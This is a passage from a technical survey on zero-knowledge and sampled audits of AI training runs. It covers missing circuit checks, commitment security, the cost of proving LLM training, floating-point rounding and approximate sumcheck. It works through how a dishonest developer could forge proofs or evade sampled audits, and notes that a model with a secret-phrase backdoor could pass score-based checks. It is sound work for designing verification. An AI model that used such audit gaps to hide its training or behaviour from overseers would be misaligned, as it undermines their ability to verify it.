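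Lattice proofs are newer and leave more room for such mistakes. In 2026 zkSecurity reviewed several implementations of LaBRADOR, a lattice-based proof system, and found three broken. The weakest had only one bit of security, so a cheater would succeed about half the time. The cause was a choice of modulus or polynomial arithmetic that is reasonable in many other lattice protocols.

### Checks removed to save time

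Even a flawless proof system can accept false training if the circuit is missing an equation. For example, if the weight update divides by 4 to apply a learning rate of ¼ and the circuit doesn't check the range of the remainder, the developer can set a weight to 100. Range checks aren't part of the training computation, so they are an obvious thing to remove when trying to make the circuit smaller.

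Some of a circuit's checks are unnecessary because frameworks assemble circuits from ready-made parts, and each part comes with all the checks it would need on its own. If one layer restricts a value to the range from 0 to 1,000 and the next restricts the same value to 0 to 255, the first check is redundant.

Removing several checks at once is more dangerous. Suppose a circuit requires

- *x* + *y* = 10
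- *x* between 0 and 10
- *y* between 0 and 10

Each range check follows from the other check and the remaining condition, so a developer can safely drop either one, but not both. With neither check in place, *x* = 1,000 and *y* = −990 satisfy the remaining condition.

*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that avoids this mistake. The tool derives what each equation implies about the range and bits of every value, and records which equations each conclusion depends on. It removes a check only if the remaining equations still imply everything the check enforced, and it rejects circular reasoning like that in the example. Every witness that satisfies the smaller circuit therefore also satisfies the original.

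In tests on circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, the tool removed 25.5% of constraints on average and 48.7% at most. Proving time fell by 33.4% on average and 72.8% at most. Existing optimizers, which use only the form of the equations, removed at most 0.4% of the constraints from the same circuits. Xue and colleagues tested ezkl and zkml, two frameworks for proving a trained network's output, but did not test any training circuits.

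In a training proof, how much work is saved by omitting these checks depends on the proof system. In the estimate for a VGG-11 iteration in plain R1CS, the bits for rounding and ReLU account for only about 4% of the 8.4 billion equations. In a sumcheck-based proof, the multiplications take far less work, so the checks make up a much larger share and cutting them is more tempting. A mistake would also do more damage than in a proof of one output. If a rounding check is missing, the developer can adjust the affected weights in every iteration, and each change carries into the next.

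A proof doesn't show whether equations are missing from the circuit, so a reviewer needs the circuit itself. A useful test is to take a valid witness, change one private value, and see whether the other private values can be adjusted so that all the equations still hold but the result is different. For an optimized circuit, the reviewer should also ask which checks were removed and why each one still follows from those that remain.

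### What the commitments rest on

Every joining method assumes that the developer can't open a commitment in two ways. For a Pedersen commitment, this depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. The problem is to find the number *a* for which *G*₂ = *a·G*₁, given two curve points *G*₁ and *G*₂. A developer who knew that *a* = 5 could commit to the weights (2, 4) and later claim that they were (7, 3), because 2 + 5 · 4 and 7 + 5 · 3 are both 22.

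| Basis of the commitments | Systems | What would let a developer swap the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms | Nova, HyperNova, Halo, zkDL | A number linking two points of the commitment key |
| Pairings on elliptic curves | KZH-fold, Mira, ZKTorch | The same, or the secret numbers from a trusted setup if the scheme has one |
| Hashes | Fractal, Arc | Two inputs with the same hash |
| Lattices | LatticeFold, Neo, SuperNeo, Symphony | A list of small numbers whose commitment is zero |

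Nova belongs in the second row when it uses pairing-based commitments, and Kaizen's row depends on which polynomial commitment it uses. Arc is a hash-based folding scheme. Nguyen and Setty object that such schemes have large verifier circuits, but even a circuit with 10 million equations would be about 0.1% of the size of the VGG-11 iteration.

A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, which would break the first two rows. This is less urgent for proofs than for encryption, because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. A proof that a regulator received and dated before such machines existed is still good evidence. Pedersen commitments also hide their contents even from an observer with unlimited computing power, so a later machine could not use them to recover the weights.

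### The lattice results of November 2026

Lattice schemes are the main candidates for folding that stays secure against quantum computers, and in November 2026 Anthropic published new results about the lattice problems behind several standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of experts, describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Module lattices have an algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. The problems include some versions of Module-LWE (learning with errors), in which an attacker must recover a hidden list from products that contain small random errors.

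Quasi-polynomial time grows more slowly than exponential time, but it can be much larger for small inputs. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³. When *n* = 512, the new attack is slower, taking 2⁷²⁹ steps instead of 2⁵¹², but when *n* = 4,096 it is faster, taking 2¹⁷²⁸ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

For the sizes in use, the actual algorithm is on the unfavourable side of that crossing. CIRG finds that it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and calls its scale "galactic". *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, and advises anyone adopting the current standards to use the strongest settings their application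 can handle.

CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Anthropic found no better classical attack, and no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

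The folding schemes Neo and SuperNeo rely on a different problem, Module-SIS (short integer solution), which is to find a list of small numbers, not all zero, whose product with a public matrix is zero modulo a fixed number. In the one-row example with the matrix (10, 37, 60) and the modulus 101, the list (−1, 3, 0) is a solution because −10 + 111 = 101. The lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) therefore have the same commitment, 10. If the scheme allows entries up to 3, the developer can swap one list for the other.

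No published assessment appears to address folding schemes, or Module-SIS at the sizes they use. The verdict on ML-DSA is mildly reassuring because that standard also relies partly on Module-SIS, but it doesn't apply directly to folding schemes, which need different parameters. Entries grow as steps are folded in, so the schemes have to tolerate larger numbers, and they often use a larger modulus than the standards do. Quantum methods can also turn some algorithms for LWE into algorithms for SIS, so a result about one problem can matter for the other. Someone would have to work out how much computation the new attack needs for the parameters of Neo, Cyclo or Symphony.

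Until then, a developer who needs protection against quantum computers can choose larger parameters or avoid the structure. With polynomials of degree 128, as in Cyclo's benchmarks, an unstructured matrix of the same dimensions contains 128 times as many independent numbers, so commitments would take far more memory and time. For encryption and signatures, CIRG advises combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A developer could do the same for proofs of training by proving each run twice, once with lattices and once with hashes or elliptic curves. This would roughly double the proving time if the two systems are equally fast.

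## How much of a real training run can be proved

Papers on proofs of training usually report the proving time for a single iteration. Added up over a whole run, these times are acceptable for small networks but far too long for large language models. Most of the reported times are also for proving exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs normally round the results of their calculations during training.

### From one iteration to a whole run

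Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, takes 22 minutes to prove an iteration with a batch of 16 images. At that rate, one pass over 50,000 images (3,125 iterations) would take about 48 days to prove. Image networks usually need many passes, and a hundred would take 13 years. Liang and colleagues give Kaizen's proving time as about 15 minutes per iteration, which would shorten the single pass to 33 days. SUMMER, Li and Fan's system, takes 70.1 seconds per iteration, so 10,000 iterations would take about 8 days.

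| System | Proving time per iteration | 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, image network | 22 minutes | 153 days |
| zkLoRA, add-on to a 13-billion-weight model | 250 seconds | 29 days, without joining the proofs |
| SUMMER, recurrent network | 70.1 seconds | 8 days |
| zkDL, fully connected network | 0.86 seconds | 2.4 hours, without recursion |

Fine-tuning often needs far fewer iterations than training from scratch. Proving a thousand iterations of the add-on training in the second row would take about three days.

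Once the developer has stored the weights from every iteration, many machines can prove iterations in parallel. With 48 machines, Kaizen could generate the iteration proofs for one pass in about a day, excluding the time to join them. If a tenth of Kaizen's 22 minutes per iteration had to run in sequence, as joining proofs in a chain does, the pass would take almost five days even with unlimited machines.

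### The distance to a large language model

The newsletter *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active for each token (a word or part of a word). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so training took at least about 350,000 updates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a larger model, with 2.8 trillion weights.

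Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes roughly 200 billion times as much arithmetic as training Kaizen's test network for one pass over 50,000 images. The language model's run takes about six operations per active weight per token, or about 10²⁵ in total, while the pass over the images takes about 5 · 10¹³. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 160,000 times as many weights, and its run has 112 times as many updates. The product of those two ratios, 18 million, is far too low an estimate because it ignores the size of each update, which processes millions of tokens instead of 16 images.

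On a single A100 GPU, *zkDL* proves about 4.5 billion training operations per second. Liang and colleagues, also using one A100, prove only the main operations of a forward pass through a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens. This takes 131 seconds, or about 100 billion operations per second. Their rate is higher mainly because large matrix products take less proving per operation. It also overstates the speed of a full proof, since it leaves out the commitments.

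*K2-Horizon* (2026) and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describe smaller models for comparison:

| Run | Tokens | Updates | GPU-years at 100 billion per second | GPU-years at 4.5 billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 0.9 billion weights | 5 trillion | 600,000 | 8,600 | 190,000 |
| LLM-jp-4, 8 billion weights | 10.5 trillion | 3.5 million | 160,000 | 3.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | At least 350,000 | 3 million | 68 million |

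Proving DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training would take 300 to 7,000 years on 10,000 GPUs, assuming the work divides perfectly among them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving takes 500,000 times as long as training, which would raise the figure to about 120,000 years. Proving would have to become roughly 300 to 100,000 times faster to finish within a year on those GPUs, and the lower figure assumes the optimistic rate. The proof for the 0.9-billion-weight model would take 1 to 19 years on the same GPUs, though training it takes only about seven GPU-years in total.

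The number of updates is a minor part of the problem. Two LLM-jp-4 models trained on the same number of tokens, but one took 3.5 million updates and the other took 2 million because its developers chose larger batches at first. A tree over 3.5 million updates has only 22 levels. Committing to the new weights after each update also adds little work. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured, one GPU would take about 60 hours to commit to 1.6 trillion weights. Over 350,000 updates, this adds 2,400 GPU-years, less than 0.1% of the lowest estimate for the arithmetic.

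Real runs also change partway through, whereas the definition of IVC applies the same step function throughout. K2-Horizon's developers changed the 375-billion-weight model's data mixture partway through training, then raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. They finished by averaging the last few checkpoints, so a proof would have to combine several states instead of extending one. DeepSeek lengthened the training texts in stages, up to a million tokens, and switched to a different form of attention during training. Each such change needs its own step function or an entry in the published settings.

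### Why sums on a GPU depend on their order

Language models commonly train in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore gives two different answers:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 rounds to 256 each time
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs usually keep running sums in a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits, in which adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again because the result is rounded. The order of a GPU's additions normally varies between runs, so this rounding can make the same program give different results on the same machine.

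In a finite field, the order in which numbers are added doesn't change the sum. Sumcheck relies on this, and so does Freivalds' test, a simple way to check a matrix product *C* = *AB*. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, the two sides add numbers in different orders, so in floating point they round differently and the test can reject a correct product. Converting every float to an exact integer makes each operation take about 121 times as much work in the finite field they use, and the prover must still show that the GPU rounded correctly.

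A difference in the last digit can grow from one iteration to the next. In the one-weight model, an iteration with *x* = 1 halves the difference between two runs, but one with *x* = 3 multiplies it by −3.5. In deep networks, a small difference can also have an abrupt effect. If a neuron's input is 0.0001 in one run and −0.0001 in the other, ReLU passes the gradient in the first and blocks it in the second. Two sets of weights that differ in a single bit also have unrelated hashes.

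A developer who wants an exact proof therefore has to train in the same arithmetic that the proof uses. SUMMER, for example, proves training with quantized numbers in a finite field. If the developer trains in floating point and repeats the run in fixed point for the proof, the proof covers only the fixed-point model. Training entirely with 8-bit integers and 32-bit sums would remove the mismatch, and current GPUs support it. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely this way.

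*OVIG* avoids the mismatch by giving up cryptographic proof of the arithmetic. A committee reruns random stretches of the training and accepts gradients that fall within a tolerance set beforehand from honest reruns on different GPUs. In tests with fixed settings, the committee wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches and caught every attack, with 14.3% extra computation. But the tolerance is empirical, and the method doesn't suit a developer with private data because the committee needs the data for its reruns.

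### Proofs that tolerate rounding

A verifier could instead accept approximately correct values. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues adapt sumcheck to prove that a sum is close to a claimed value (*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*). The verifier makes the usual checks but allows a small difference in each.

This gives a cheater a new option. Take the gradients 1, 4, 3 and 6 again, which add up to 14, and suppose the verifier tolerates a difference of 0.1 and picks challenges between 0 and 1. A prover who claims 15 can proceed as follows:

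1. Instead of the honest line 5 + 4*X*₁, it sends 5.9 + 3.1*X*₁. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 14.9, which is close enough to 15.
2. The verifier picks 0.8, where the prover's line is 8.38 and the honest one 8.2. The error has shrunk from 1 to 0.18.
3. The prover sends 2.68 + 2.92*X*₂. The values add up to 8.28, which is close enough to 8.38.
4. The verifier picks 0.5. The line gives 4.14 and *g* itself gives 4.1, so the verifier accepts.

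In exact sumcheck, a false claim becomes true only if a challenge hits one of a few points. With a tolerance, a cheating prover can instead shrink the error gradually over the rounds. Bitan and colleagues bound how quickly the error can shrink, using results about how often a polynomial that is large somewhere can be small at a random point. The error a cheater can hide is at most the tolerance multiplied by a factor that is exponential in the product of the number of rounds and the degree.

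For the product of two lists with 2³⁰ entries, the verifier is guaranteed to reject a false claim at least half the time only if the error is at least 2¹¹¹ times the tolerance. To reduce the chance of a miss below 2⁻³⁰, the error must be 2²²⁷ times the tolerance. The verifier's checks therefore need 111 or 227 more bits of precision, respectively, than the result they certify. A GPU's 32-bit format offers far less, although the prover needs the extra precision for relatively few operations.

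Fiat-Shamir makes this much worse, because a cheater can privately retry each round until it gets a challenge that reduces the error. Over the complex numbers, if the chance of fooling a live verifier in an *r*-round protocol is *ε*, the chance that one attempt at a round makes enough progress is roughly *ε* to the power 2/*r*. With *ε* = 2⁻⁴⁰ and 30 rounds, that is about one in six, so a forgery takes only about six attempts per round. Bitan and colleagues describe an attack that nearly reaches this bound. Forcing the cheater to make 2¹⁰⁰ attempts in a round would require *ε* = 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, which means about 6,000 extra bits of precision if precision keeps growing at the same rate. Recursive proofs and folding normally depend on Fiat-Shamir, so approximate sumcheck can't simply replace the exact version in Kaizen or NeutronNova. Approximate sumcheck also lacks a polynomial commitment that stays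 sound under approximation.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* extends the idea from single sums to whole circuits, in the style of GKR. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within a small threshold of the circuit's exact value, and almost always rejects an output outside a larger threshold. Between the two thresholds, the verifier may accept or reject. The order of the GPU's additions no longer matters, provided the result is accurate enough. The protocol sets its tolerances backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every layer despite the verifier's own rounding.

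The precision needed to guarantee this grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. A single circuit for 10,000 iterations is 10,000 times as deep as a circuit for one, so if one iteration needed 1,000 bits per number, the whole run would need about 10 million bits per number.

Proving each iteration separately keeps the precision fixed but lets errors add up. Honest rounding errors partly cancel, but a dishonest developer can push a weight in the same direction every time. If each proof allows a weight to be off by 0.0001, the weight can be off by 1 after 10,000 iterations. The tolerance for each iteration therefore has to be small enough to keep the total error acceptable over the whole run, even if later iterations amplify earlier errors.

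The circuits are also limited to additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax need approximations. The zero-knowledge version sends data that grows with the size of the private inputs, which in training include the weights. In a version that sends less data, the verifier keeps its random choices secret, so the developer can't publish a proof for everyone to check. Both protocols advance the theory of approximate proofs, but neither yet provides a way to combine the iterations of a training run into one short public proof.

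### Replacing some of the iteration proofs

Xia and colleagues distinguish proofs that cover every update from proofs that training, or the finished model, has a particular property. The second kind can take far less work, but it answers a narrower question:

| Method | What an accepted proof establishes | What recursion over every update adds |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a near-optimum | The committed weights lie within a stated distance of the best weights for the committed data | The starting weights and the updates that led to the result |
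| zkLLMPoT | The committed weights reach a stated score on sequences the auditor chose afterwards | A link to the training data and the training procedure |
| Sampled steps | The values opened in the chosen steps agree with the published hashes and the declared operations | The steps and values that nobody sampled |

**Near an optimum.** Proofs of this kind appeared at the computer-security conference CCS in 2025. The one-weight model shows why they don't need the training history. Over all three examples together, the gradient is 6*w* − 19, which is zero at *w* = 19/6, or about 3.17. At the final weight of 3.5, the gradient is 2. Because it changes by 6 for every unit of *w*, the weight must be 2/6, or 0.33, away from the optimum. With many weights, a similar rule holds if the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards at a rate of at least *μ* in every direction:

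distance from the optimum ≤ length of the gradient / *μ*

The developer can prove one gradient over the whole dataset, which takes the same work whether training ran for three iterations or three million. For such problems, this can give a stronger guarantee than proving every update. Training on the same three examples in reverse order gave 4.25, and if the developer can choose the order, a recursive proof would be valid for either 3.5 or 4.25. If they must instead prove that the weight is within 0.5 of the optimum, they can do so for 3.5 but not for 4.25, so trying different orders or seeds gains them very little.

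A deep network's loss has many low points and flat regions instead of this bowl shape, so a small gradient is weak evidence that the weights are close to the best ones. Developers also usually stop training a language model well before the gradient reaches zero.

**A score on the auditor's data.** In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues' system, the auditor can ask for more than a test score. The auditor can ask for the loss on a particular text to look for signs that the model memorized it, since an unusually low loss suggests the model has seen the text. For a fairness check, the developer proves the difference in loss between two groups of examples. The developer can also prove that the model improves on an earlier committed model.

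Each check covers only the sequences the auditor picks. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 sequences take about 36 hours for a 13-billion-weight model, and this counts only the operations in the benchmark. If a secret phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, the model will pass unless the auditor happens to include that phrase. The proof also covers a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so a score close to the acceptance limit may not hold for the floating-point model that users get. A recursive proof of training wouldn't rule out a hidden behaviour either, but it would show that the model came from the committed data, which an auditor could then inspect or test separately.

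**Sampled steps.** In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check the floating-point computation of a frontier training run directly:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training step.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of six sets of values per layer in every step. A device installed by the auditor separately hashes the traffic between machines.
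3. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor picks steps, and entries within them, at random.
4. The developer reruns the chosen steps and proves that the entries follow from the committed inputs under the GPU's own rounding rules.

Each multiply-add takes about 90 constraints this way. For a model with 405 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, the dimensions in the paper imply about 2 · 10¹⁷ constraints for the matrix products in one step. (The paper's own total is about 25 times higher.) At the assumed speed of a billion constraints per second across 1,024 GPUs, proving the 2 · 10¹⁷ constraints would take seven years. The auditor therefore checks 4,605 random entries of most matrix products, which reduces the estimate to seven hours.

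How well this works depends on how many entries are wrong:

| Wrong entries in a matrix | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| One entry out of 33.6 million | 99.99% |

The same applies to whole steps. Sampling is very good at finding violations that affect much of a run. If a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps use examples outside the committed dataset, and checking seven random steps finds at least one of them with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a limit on total computing power would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

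A developer who swaps in stolen weights halfway through training has to falsify only one step. The suggested audit for a run of 100,000 steps includes ten full-step proofs, which have a 0.01% chance of covering that step. If the developer altered 1,000 steps, the auditor would still need 458 full-step proofs for a 99% chance of checking at least one of them. Those proofs would cost $6.4 million at the estimated $14,000 each.

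The paper argues that the links between steps form a chain from the first weights to the last, but that follows only if somebody checks every link. It also appeals to the PCP theorem, which shows that a verifier can check a long proof by reading a few random places. That theorem requires an encoding that spreads any error over much of the proof. An ordinary record of training has no such encoding, so a false step stays in one place, where random checks can miss it.

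The auditor could narrow this gap by checking a few thousand entries of the weight update in every step. By the paper's constraint counts, proving these checks for the whole run would take less than two hours. The developer could then reach the stolen weights only through false gradients. Adam limits how far a single gradient can move a weight, so the developer would normally need many false steps, and random checks would be more likely to find one.

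The proposal's headline figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 2 to 10% extra work during training and a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. They measured only the part of the training overhead that comes from doing additions in a fixed order, and on a much smaller model. The estimate of seven hours per step assumes a proving speed they haven't yet tested on these circuits and a group of only 2,048 tokens. An update of K2-Horizon's smallest model combines the gradients of 4,096 such groups, so an auditor would have to sample groups as well or accept a much longer proof.

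They say nobody has yet proved a full backward pass in native floating point, even for a language model with a million weights. They call this the riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol. The current design does not cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.
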